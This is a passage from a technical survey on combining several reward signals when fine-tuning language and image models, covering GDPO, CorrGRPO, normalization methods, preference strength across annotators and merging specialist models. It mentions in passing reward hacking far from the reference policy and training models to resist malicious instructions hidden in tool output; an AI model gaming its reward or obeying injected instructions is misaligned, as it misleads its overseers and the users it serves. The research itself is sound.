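| Accuracy, format | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Accuracy, format, length | 1.013 | 1.089 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| Accuracy, format, length, structure | 1.116 | 1.257 | 0.519 | 0.516 |

GDPO was clearly ahead in training reward with three or more rewards, but on new prompts it led only with three rewards. Even that lead is uncertain, because GRPO's accuracy varied widely across the seven runs. Its standard deviation was 0.076, compared with 0.012 for GDPO, so the gap of 0.049 is only about 1.7 standard errors. This suggests that GDPO may have helped more by avoiding bad runs than by improving typical ones. With two rewards, the setting closest to Liu and colleagues' own experiment, GDPO showed no benefit. The experiments differ in ways that could matter, including the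 rewards and the amount of data in each update, which was only 32 responses for Olaleye and colleagues.

They also identify a possible weakness of GDPO in their setup. When all the responses to a prompt earn some credit for accuracy, the format reward is the same for all of them and has no effect. The length reward still varies slightly, between 0.61 and about 0.76, and z-scoring scales these small differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

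Olaleye and colleagues' own method whitens the z-scores, as Bai and colleagues did for LongCat-Flash, but then multiplies them by unequal weights. This can turn a reward into a penalty. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, and a correlation of ρ between them, the second reward's weight after whitening is

½ · [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)].

As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit and the weight becomes negative. This happens when ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. With two equally weighted rewards, the second fraction is zero, so neither weight can become negative. In a test on math problems, accuracy had a weight of 1 and correct formatting had a weight of 0.3. Early in training, the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98, which changed the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for formatting. The format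 reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, while accuracy kept rising.

Hu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO with their own CorrGRPO on Python programming, using seven rewards, such as for having valid syntax, passing all the tests and running quickly. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
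|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. CorrGRPO scored higher than both at every size. On the test set from the same source as the training problems, the largest model solved 15.8% of the problems with GRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 24.1% with CorrGRPO.

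CorrGRPO changes only how strongly each prompt affects training, so its lead can't come from a better balance between rewards within a prompt. On this task it also made the advantages smaller overall. The seven rewards add up to at most 1.5, so the standard deviation of the total, which GRPO divides by, can be no more than about 0.75. CorrGRPO's divisor is at least 1 unless some rewards are negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues observed that the model's outputs stayed varied for longer, which would fit with smaller updates. Shrinking all of GRPO's advantages by a constant factor would help show whether the lead comes from using the correlations or just from smaller updates.

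In Hu and colleagues' other experiments, which did not include GDPO, CorrGRPO's benefit over GRPO ranged from large to nonexistent. They trained models to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool output, then scored them on both abilities together. Using CorrGRPO instead of GRPO raised the score from 60% to 90% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 84% to 86% for one with 7 billion, but lowered it slightly for one with 8 billion. In tool calling, it raised the share of entirely correct calls by 1.4 to 4.2 points, or one to three examples in a test set of 80.

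### Comparisons with a tuned sum

Rescaling each reward by a fixed factor is equivalent to changing its weight, so if normalized rewards do better than an untuned sum, the reason may be only that the sum had poor weights.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter baseline when they tested the log-sigmoid transformation, which adds the log-probabilities of beating a reference response on each quality. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. For the raw sum, they tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result. They also varied the KL penalty to compare models that had moved equally far from the reference policy.

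A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the responses. A response counted as a success only if it scored higher on both qualities than the starting model's median response to the same prompt. The transformed rewards did better than the best-weighted raw sum at every distance from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain close to the reference policy, where reward hacking is rare, to the requirement that a response be good on both qualities. Far from the reference policy, the raw sum's success rate declined and the gap became much larger.

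They also tested the transformation without any training, by generating up to 191 responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed rewards again did better, so their advantage doesn't come only from making training more stable.

Further experiments on single rewards tested the two steps separately. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as one would expect, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. Only the combination improved results. It also made the model less likely to write answers as lists or advise people to consult a professional such as a doctor or lawyer, both of which the raw rewards had encouraged.

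These experiments are the best controlled, but the test favors the transformation, which is designed to produce responses that are both helpful and harmless. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness would measure success differently. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference dataset as the two used in training, so it may share some of their mistakes.

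In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained image models with GDPO, which z-scores each reward separately, and with a fixed-weight sum. They used two rewards: PickScore, which predicts which images people will like, and a checklist reward, which measures how many of the prompt's requirements an image meets. They expected weights for a raw sum to be extremely hard to tune because the two rewards vary so differently. Yet when an AI judge compared images from the two methods, GDPO won only 51.3% of the time. Ban and colleagues present this as an improvement, but with 1,000 test prompts, a result that close to 50% could easily be chance.

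The choice of rewards mattered far more than the choice of normalization. Ban and colleagues also trained a model on a linear combination of four rewards that predict people's preferences, with weights chosen to balance their scales. The AI judge preferred this model to the starting model only 38.2% of the time. Human raters preferred the model trained on PickScore and the checklist to the four-reward model in 70.2% of comparisons, and to the starting model in 55.9%. The raters did not compare GDPO with the fixed-weight sum, so the evidence on normalization comes only from the AI judge.

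Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from human votes in a follow-up, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an image model with 32 billion parameters, on equally weighted z-scores computed over each batch. In blind votes on a public website, its rating rose by 69 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the starting model. But the training method had several other new components, and the main experiments that removed components one at a time all kept the z-scores, so they don't measure the z-scores' effect.

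One of those experiments does concern how to combine rewards. The researchers had detectors for known exploits, such as unrequested garbled text. When they added the detectors' outputs as another reward, the trained model beat the starting model 52.6% of the time according to an AI judge. When they instead used a detected exploit to cancel any positive preference reward for that image, the win rate was 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the 10.9-point difference is much larger than GDPO's margin over the fixed-weight sum, where its win rate was 1.3 points above 50%.

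### Z-scores against ranks, and a missing comparison

There is far less evidence about which formula to use once a developer has decided to normalize each reward separately. In the closest test on language models, Bai and colleagues replaced GDPO's z-scores with their compromise between z-scores and ranks. They trained a smaller model from the same family as LongCat-Flash on a mixture of instruction following, writing, math and programming. All scores are percentages.

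| Test | Before training | Z-scores | Compromise with ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.64 | 78.56 | 81.70 |
| Math (AIME 2024) | 59.58 | 58.54 | 59.69 |
| Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) | 12.90 | 14.00 | 12.30 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 30.10 | 24.00 | 27.50 |
| Programming (FullStackBench) | 55.57 | 55.87 | 56.19 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 82.93 | 83.54 | 85.37 |
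| Programming (MBPP+) | 77.84 | 77.25 | 77.78 |

The compromise did better on six of the seven tests, but several of the gains are tiny. It solved three more problems out of 164 on HumanEval+ and two more out of 378 on MBPP+. Both methods left the model worse at creative writing than it was before training. When Bai and colleagues added whitening, the creative-writing score fell further, to 21.50, while five of the other six scores rose. They then trained the full-size LongCat-Flash with both changes. It did much better than with GRPO on creative writing (89.0% against 82.5%) and hard prompts (76.1% against 65.8%), with mixed results in math and programming. That experiment didn't test plain z-scores, so we can't tell from it how much the ranks contributed.

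None of these language-model experiments used min-max normalization. The recommender *OneTrans-GSR* compared multiplied min-max scores with added z-scores, so both the normalization and the way scores were combined differed. The molecule-design test in which z-scores did much better than min-max added the scores in both cases, but it did not test ranks. None of these researchers trained one language model on the same rewards with min-max, z-scores and quantiles in turn.

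Such a test would have to control for how far each formula moves the policy. One formula could perform better merely because its scores were larger, unless the researchers tuned the KL penalty separately for each, as Wang and colleagues did for raw and transformed rewards.

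## Whether a person's larger scores mean stronger preferences

When each reward model represents a person, a wider spread of scores might reflect stronger preferences, which the developer ought to respect. Someone whose scores run from 0 to 40 may care more about the outcome than someone whose scores run from 0 to 1, or the two reward models may just use different scales.

An example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how much depends on whether larger scores mean stronger preferences. Three equally common types of reader score summaries by length. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The last four columns show each method's totals, with the winners in bold.

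| Summary | A | B | C | Raw sum | Min-max | Z-scores | Responses beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | **4** | 1.0 | −0.31 | 2 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1.5** | **0.63** | **4** |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 1.0 | −0.31 | 2 |

All three normalizations choose the medium summary, because they give C's one-point preference as much influence as the four-point preferences of A and B. If points measure how much readers care, A and B miss out on what they strongly want so that C can get what C mildly prefers. If C's scores are small only because of how C's reward model was trained, the medium summary is a sensible compromise, since it is C's favorite and nobody's last choice.

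### The arguments for removing and keeping scale

Alamdari and colleagues argue for removing the scale of each person's rewards. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, so an observer who watched them act optimally could not tell the two sets of rewards apart. But it can change which policy has the highest total reward across people, so the group's decision would depend on a scale that nobody can observe. Alamdari and colleagues add that economists and philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can compare one person's utility with another's.

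This argument is strongest for rewards inferred from optimal behavior. Noisy comparisons provide more information because, under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses one option over another determines the size of the gap between their rewards.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for keeping the scale of people's rewards. More than one set of rewards can fit the same comparisons, so the paper looks for ways of combining rewards that rank responses in the same order whichever set a developer uses. Maximizing the lowest reward fails this test, because adding a constant to the rewards for one type of person leaves the fit unchanged but can change which type has the lowest reward. The product of rewards fails for a similar reason. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums pass. It recommends the plain average over people, since any other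 weights would count some people more than others.

The proof assumes that everyone's choices follow the same curve, so a given gap in reward always means the same choice probability. If one type chose more carelessly than the others, the unit of its rewards would be unknown too. Doubling those rewards could then change how a weighted sum ranks the responses, and the sum would also fail the test. The proof therefore supports adding rewards that already share a unit, but the shared unit comes from an assumption about how people choose.

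*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies weighted sums of utilities by citing a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that a social preference must take the form of a weighted sum if it satisfies the standard axioms for choice under risk and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. It has a similar limit, because it doesn't determine the weights, and changing the unit of a person's utility has the same effect as changing their weight.

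### Strong feeling, consistent choosing and training

Three things can widen the gap between two responses in a person's reward model. As a simplification, we can write

gap = t · c · Δ,

where Δ is how much better the person considers the first response, c is how consistently they choose what they consider better, and t is how far training stretched or shrank the scores. Developers can estimate t by checking the reward model's predicted probabilities against new choices. Separating c from Δ is harder, because choice frequencies depend only on their product.

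*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) includes a term like c in its model, multiplying each person's reward by a number that depends on their characteristics. The paper interprets this number as the person's rationality, but a high number would also describe someone who chooses no more carefully than others but has stronger preferences.

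Limited attention can also make a gap small. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

default + attention × Δ,

where the default covers habits such as preferring a familiar format. A comparison can be close to 50–50 because the responses are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice, as with a subtle error in a fluent answer. If a person pays equal attention to every comparison, their attention only rescales their rewards. Two people with the same values can then have very different spreads because one of them reads more carefully.

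Uneven attention can even reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B above A. Xing also proves that choice probabilities alone can't determine the rewards, because for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

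Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual people's preferences from their choices in four areas. When allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people differed mostly in the magnitude of their preferences. In trolley problems and comparisons of chatbot responses, they differed in direction. The magnitudes come from Bradley–Terry fits, so a large one could mean that a person feels strongly or that they apply a simple rule without exception.

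### Data that could separate them

Ratings can help if people rate each response twice. The average difference between two responses' ratings indicates Δ, and the variation between repeated ratings of the same response indicates c. However, people use rating scales differently, and a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

Response times can also help. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random noise, until it reaches a barrier. The speed at which it drifts toward the better option, μ, equals the difference in reward. The height of the barrier, a, reflects how cautious the person is. With the noise variance set to 1, the standard formulas are

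P(better response chosen) = σ(2aμ), and average time = (a/μ) · tanh(aμ),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose one person has μ = 1 and a = 1, and another has μ = 0.5 and a = 2. Both choose the better response 88% of the time, so their comparisons yield identical gaps. But the second person takes four times as long, which reveals that their preference is half as strong and their caution twice as great.

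In practice, response times are a less reliable signal of preference strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that they often correlate with the reward gaps that models learn from comparisons alone, but also discusses complications in using them. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper in economic theory, points out that some response times may result purely from noise and carry no information about utility. Comparing preference strength between people also requires assuming that everyone's noise is equal, because doubling a person's drift, barrier and noise standard deviation together would leave their choices and response times unchanged.

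A third approach is to ask what people would give up for a better response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. One answer to a question about data structures consisted only of a spreadsheet error message, and an annotator valued replacing it with a real answer at 6.34. Replacing an adequate explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal one was valued at 0.13. The annotators said stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer than making an ordinary comparison.

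Whitfill and Slocum prove that, even with one person, no training method that uses only comparisons within prompts can always find the best model, because such comparisons don't show whether fixing a medical error on one prompt is worth making two other answers slightly worse. On new pairs, a model trained on the stated payments predicted those payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some of that advantage may come from units, since only the first model learned to predict amounts of money.

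Payments do not settle how to compare the strength of different people's preferences, because five dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of that annotator's payments. This keeps the ratios between one annotator's preferences but gives every annotator the same spread, as z-scores do. They can do this because they are trying to serve only the developer's preference and explicitly set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences.

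A developer could instead give everyone the same number of points to distribute. Aziz notes that research on dividing goods often makes an equivalent assumption, called unit-sum, in which each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1. Each person can then show which issues matter most to them, but not that they care more overall than someone else does. The developer has chosen to treat people equally, without measuring whether their preferences are equally strong.

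### Experiments with rewards for different people

An early experiment with real people found no sign that it mattered how their rewards were combined. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked small groups in the UK to write opinions on political questions. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each one. The researchers then selected statements by the average, product or minimum of the predictions, assuming for simplicity that preferences were "cardinal and comparable."

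When the groups rated the selected statements, no selection method reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the statement chosen for its average agreement had higher minimum agreement than the one chosen for its minimum agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raised dissenters' agreement.

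The reward model's scale may have contributed too. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, but the researchers converted these ratings into comparisons for training and dropped pairs that differed by one point or less, so a pair rated 1 and 7 counted the same as a pair rated 3 and 5. Each comparison also involved only one person's opinion, so training didn't prevent the reward model from adding a different constant to the scores for each opinion. These offsets can change whose predicted agreement is lowest.

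Poddar and colleagues compared ways of rescaling people's rewards in a simulated maze. Each simulated user wanted an agent to go to a goal of their favorite color. The researchers trained one policy to serve all the users, giving it each user's taste as inferred by the reward model. They tried four versions of the reward:

- the raw scores;
- each user's scores divided by that user's mean over a set of sampled positions;
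- all scores divided by the maximum for any user;
- win probabilities against other sampled positions.

Win probabilities had the highest success rate. The raw scores and division by the maximum did reasonably well, but the researchers called division by the mean "catastrophic." In a second task, where a robot arm moved objects, division by the maximum did about as well as win probabilities.

Poddar and colleagues attribute the failure to highly biased rewards. The arbitrary offset in Bradley–Terry scores could explain the bias. Suppose a user's preferred position scores 50 points higher than another. If the scores are 100 and 50, dividing by their mean gives 1.33 and 0.67. If they are 50 and 0, it gives 2 and 0. If they are 10 and −40, the mean is negative, so the preferred position gets −0.67 and the other gets 2.67. Z-scores avoid this problem because they subtract the mean.

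The maze results are weak evidence about fair compromises, because each user got behavior tailored to them and nobody had to give anything up. They do show that scale differences can make it harder to train one network for many users. A developer might reasonably remove those differences for that reason, even if they reflected real differences in how strongly users felt.

Alamdari and colleagues tested compromises in a simulation where an inspector can check at most one of five warehouses at each step, and unchecked warehouses tend to deteriorate until an incident occurs. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points, multiplied by a personal factor, for an incident at one of them. With five people, these factors range from 0.25 to 5, so one person's penalty can be 20 times as large as another's for the same incident.

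The table shows averages over ten random versions of the simulation. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results, so higher is better. The last two rules use only each person's ranking of the possible policies.

| Rule | Gini, five people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same | Gini, ten people with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare, same |
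|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest raw minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximizing the raw sum almost ignored one person, while both rank-based rules produced nearly equal results in the five-person case. But Alamdari and colleagues computed both measures after range-normalizing each person's results, which assumes that scale should not count. Suppose a factor of 5 means that an incident really hurts someone 20 times as much as it hurts a person with a factor of 0.25. Guarding the first person's warehouse more closely could then be fair, but it would still score worse on these measures.

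Inspections could serve as a common unit in the simulation, because each one lowers everyone's score by one point, whatever their personal factor. Someone with a factor of 5 would accept 20 times as many inspections to prevent the same incident as someone with a factor of 0.25, which is a form of willingness to pay. This willingness indicates strength of preference only if inspections burden everyone equally.

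Alamdari and colleagues did not test the sum of range-normalized rewards, so their results show that raw sums do badly when judged by a range-normalized standard, but not that ranks do better than min-max scaling.

### Exaggeration

If larger scores bring more influence, people have a reason to exaggerate. Annotators who only make comparisons can't report a large number, but they can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their actual preferences would lead them to. For example, someone with a slight preference for short answers might honestly pick them 73% of the time but could pick them every time instead. The gap between their scores for short and long answers would then grow from 1 to as large as training allows.

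The table shows which methods let a person gain by multiplying all their scores by the same number, and which let them gain by misreporting their views of particular responses.

| Method | Inflating all scores | Misreporting particular responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | Can help | Can help |
| Soft ranks or log-sigmoid | Can help | Can help |
| Min-max | No effect | Can help |
| Z-scores | No effect | Can help |
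| Hard ranks | No effect | Can help |
| Nash product of gains over the reference policy | No effect | Can help |
| Separate vote on each pair of responses | No effect | Cannot help |

In the six-response example, a won under z-scores by 1.61 to 1.56. If the person behind B, whose favorite is b, had scored a at 10 instead of 11, b would have won by 1.59 to 1.49. When we instead counted how many others each response beat, c won. If the person behind A had reported the order a, e, d, c, b, f, their favorite, a, would have won that count with 7 points, against 6 for its closest rivals.

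The best way to exaggerate depends on the formula. Under min-max, a person can score every response they want to help at 1 and every response they want to block at 0 without reducing their influence on any choice. Z-scores have a fixed variance, so widening one gap leaves less for the others. Someone who cares only about whether a beats b would put those two at opposite ends and the other four exactly halfway between. That produces a gap of about 3.5 between a and b, compared with 1.3 for A's honest scores.

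Alamdari and colleagues expect every reasonable voting rule over policies to be open to manipulation, as a classic theorem establishes for ordinary elections. They consider manipulation difficult in practice when a system infers rewards from behavior, because a person would have to act so that the system infers a false reward that benefits them. Misreporting a comparison takes much less planning.

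The last row of the table comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues. Assuming that a person's welfare adds up across choices, they prove that nobody can gain by lying if each choice between two responses is decided by a separate vote that counts only which response each person picks. Standard training on pooled comparisons approaches such a vote if annotators are perfectly consistent and the training prompts match the deployment prompts.

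Such votes can't protect a minority with strong feelings. Suppose nine people prefer the first of two responses by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers the second by 100. The first response wins, although the second's total is 91 points higher. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a version that answers each prompt as a randomly chosen person would, and prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The loss was limited in their four datasets, but they measured it with the same fitted magnitudes, which may partly reflect how consistently people choose.

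A system that gives stronger preferences more weight needs a way to discourage people from exaggerating. Real payments would do this, though they would also favor the rich. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators only stated what they would pay, so they could have exaggerated without paying anything.

Limits on harm offer some protection without comparing how strongly different people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest requiring that no one end up worse off than if the system had chosen between responses at random. They also propose capping a person's loss at a set fraction of the most they could have gained. Neither limit changes if someone doubles all their scores. But many policies may satisfy the limits, and Wojtowicz and colleagues choose among them by maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, which depends on each person's scale.

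## Reward scale when models are merged instead of rewards

A developer can train a separate policy on each reward and merge the policies afterward, instead of combining the rewards and training one policy on the result. The developer then never has to add one reward model's scores to another's, but differences in reward scale can still affect the merged policy, depending on how the separate policies are trained and whether the developer merges their parameters or their output probabilities.

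### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed merging parameters in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each reward. The resulting specialists have parameters θ₁ to θₙ.
2. Average the specialists' parameters, using coefficients λ₁ to λₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. The merged model's parameters are λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ.
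3. Try different coefficients on validation examples and keep the ones that score best by the user's criterion.

The merged model is the same size as one specialist and takes no more compute to run. Merging needs only two training runs for two rewards, whereas training on summed rewards needs a new run for every set of objective weights.

A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so there is no guarantee that an average of two good models is any good. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward k as the average of the specialists' scores:

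Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ).

The second hypothesis is that the merged models make up the Pareto front, at least among the models that the same training procedure could produce. Both hypotheses rely on the shared starting point, which keeps the specialists' parameters close together. Neither depends on the rewards' units, because rescaling a reward changes both sides of the inequality in the same way and doesn't change which models are on the Pareto front.

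To test the hypotheses, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B to write summaries, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared merged models with models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, measuring the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where lower is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for summed rewards, so merging was about 8% worse. On Reddit posts, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186, so merging was about 1% better.

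Merging worked best when the rewards were similar. In an image-generation test with two aesthetic reward models, giving the second specialist a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 improved even the first specialist's own reward. With two image-captioning metrics that conflicted more, training on their sum did better than merging. Rame and colleagues expect merging to do worse when rewards are fully opposed, because the specialists' parameters then move further apart.

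### How averaging parameters treats units

A simplified model from the appendix of *Rewarded soups* shows what happens to scale. Suppose each reward falls off with the squared distance from its best parameters:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ · ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

The number ηᵢ is the reward's steepness, and doubling all of the reward's scores doubles it. To maximize the sum of the rewards with objective weights wᵢ, set the derivative to zero:

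w₁η₁(θ − θ₁) + … + wₙηₙ(θ − θₙ) = 0.

The solution is an average of the specialists, with coefficients proportional to wᵢηᵢ, where wᵢ is the objective weight and ηᵢ is the steepness of reward i. If two rewards have steepnesses of 1 and 4, equal objective weights give merging coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8.

A developer can't recover these numbers from the specialists' parameters, because multiplying a reward by 4 doesn't move its peak. Merging the specialists with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore produces the same model whatever units the rewards are in. In this simplified setting, merging this way has the same effect as dividing each reward by its steepness before adding them.

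With two rewards, dividing by steepness is a form of range normalization. Reward 1 falls by η₁ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² from its own specialist to the other, and reward 2 falls by η₂ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². Because the distance is the same, dividing each reward by its steepness gives both the same range between the two specialists. Averaging the parameters therefore normalizes the rewards implicitly.

Reward scale regains some of its effect if a penalty keeps each specialist near the starting model. For small changes, a KL penalty behaves roughly like a squared distance, so suppose training subtracts β · ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting point. Specialist i then moves only a fraction ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + β) of the way to its optimum. The table continues the example with steepnesses of 1 and 4. The middle columns show how far each model moves from the starting point toward the two optima.

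| β | Distance covered by specialists 1 and 2 | Merged equally | Trained on the equally weighted sum | Coefficients that would match the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.40 | 0.14 and 0.57 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 and 0.29 | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.44 and 0.56 |

Without a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the merged model. With a strong penalty, the merged model is close to one trained on the sum of the raw rewards, because the model trained on the larger reward moves further from the initial model. A developer who raises the penalty coefficient β to prevent reward hacking therefore also shifts the balance between the rewards, even if the merging coefficients stay the same.

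Real rewards are steeper in some directions than in others, so the best coefficient can differ from one parameter to the next. Rame and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting loss. Suppose the weights are equal and each reward drops by the same amount from its own specialist model to the other. If the two rewards' steepness differs by at most a factor of 2 in any direction, the best merged model falls short of the true optimum by at most 2.8% of that drop. For a factor of 10, the limit is 17%. Changing a reward's units doesn't cause this loss, because it changes the steepness by the same factor in every direction and a single coefficient can correct for it.

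### Later tests and successors

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, compared rewarded soups with a single model that reads the objective weights in its prompt. They used versions of PaLM 2 and scaled all rewards to roughly 0 to 1. The single model offered better trade-offs than rewarded soups, both between helpfulness and harmlessness and between two measures of summary quality. Part of the difference came from the training method. When they trained the specialists with the same method as the single model, the merged models reached the highest scores on each individual reward. The merged models still did worse at intermediate weights, because each specialist was poor at the objective it hadn't trained on.

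*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) also warns that merging very different specialists can produce a model that does badly on every objective. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning keep more of their abilities after merging than models fine-tuned on example answers. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning making smaller parameter changes as a model converges.

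The simplest way to use a rewarded soup is to set the merging coefficients equal to the user's objective weights. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab et al., 2026) found that this lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarization task. Differences in steepness would produce such a loss, but the paper emphasizes that the best coefficients also vary with the prompt. Its method uses a small network to choose each layer's coefficients based on the model's internal state. This produced better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups on three tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. On one of them, a conversational assistant with three rewards, training a separate model for each set of objective weights still did better.

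Other successors instead change how the specialists are trained. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains each one on a mixture of data weighted toward its own domain, so that the specialists are compatible before merging. Bone Soups, which Kong and colleagues describe as an improvement on rewarded soups, trains each specialist on several rewards at once. If a developer combines those rewards by adding their scores, the rewards need a common unit again.

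### Multiplying output probabilities

A developer can also leave the parameters alone and combine the probabilities that the specialists assign to each response. Suppose all the specialists started from the reference policy π₀ and trained to the optimum with the same KL penalty. Specialist i's probabilities are then proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). If the objective weights add up to 1, raising each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

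π₁^w₁ · … · πₙ^wₙ ∝ π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β).

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of raw rewards, which Xiong and Singh trace to a 2024 method called MOD. The result of multiplying the specialists' probabilities therefore depends on the rewards' units, just as the result of adding the rewards does.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and β is 1. Reward 1 is 1 point higher for the first response, and reward 2 is 4 points higher for the second. The specialist trained on reward 1 then produces the first response 73% of the time, and the specialist trained on reward 2 produces it 2% of the time. The equally weighted product of the two specialists produces it 18% of the time, the same as a policy trained on the equally weighted sum of the rewards. If reward 2's scores were ten times as large, that 18% would fall to practically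 zero.

Picking one of the two specialists at random to answer each prompt instead produces the first response 37% of the time. This rate stays at 37% when reward 2's scores are multiplied by ten, because the second specialist already gives the same response almost every time. As with soft ranks, a large reward has limited influence, here because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

Language models generate text one token at a time, so in practice developers combine the specialists' next-token probabilities at each step. This only approximates the product over whole responses, and it requires running every specialist.

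Xiong and Singh compared parameter averaging with MOD, using specialists for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor that all started from the same model. They measured the distance between each merged model's rewards and a target set of acceptable rewards. MOD came closer in seven of ten settings, by margins that ranged from negligible to large (0.079 against 0.666 with weights of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness). The measure assumes a common scale, since it adds the squared shortfalls on different rewards.

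*MPO* multiplies probabilities too. If the developer sets the weights in advance, the baseline that MPO subtracts from each reward cancels, like any other offset. The baseline matters when MPO chooses the weights so as to help the worst-off objective. It then looks for the λ that minimizes

average over prompts of log[sum over responses y of π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · … · πₙ(y | x)^λₙ].

The sum in brackets is 1 if the specialists are identical or one has all the weight, and smaller when specialists that disagree share the weight. A specialist that adds little can therefore get a weight near zero. This happened to the humor specialist in a test with three objectives and β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues note that the harmlessness specialist already scored well on humor in that test.

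Each merged model's score was its lowest win rate against the starting model on any of the three objectives. With β at 0.5, the scores were 53.1% for MPO, 50.0% for a rewarded soup and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With β at 0.1, they were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%. The soup used equal coefficients while MPO optimized its own, so the results don't show whether multiplying probabilities is better than averaging parameters.

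The specialists in *MPO* were trained with direct preference optimization, so their implied rewards are in the Bradley–Terry unit. As a result, a dataset with more consistent choices produces a more influential specialist.

### When training has already removed the units

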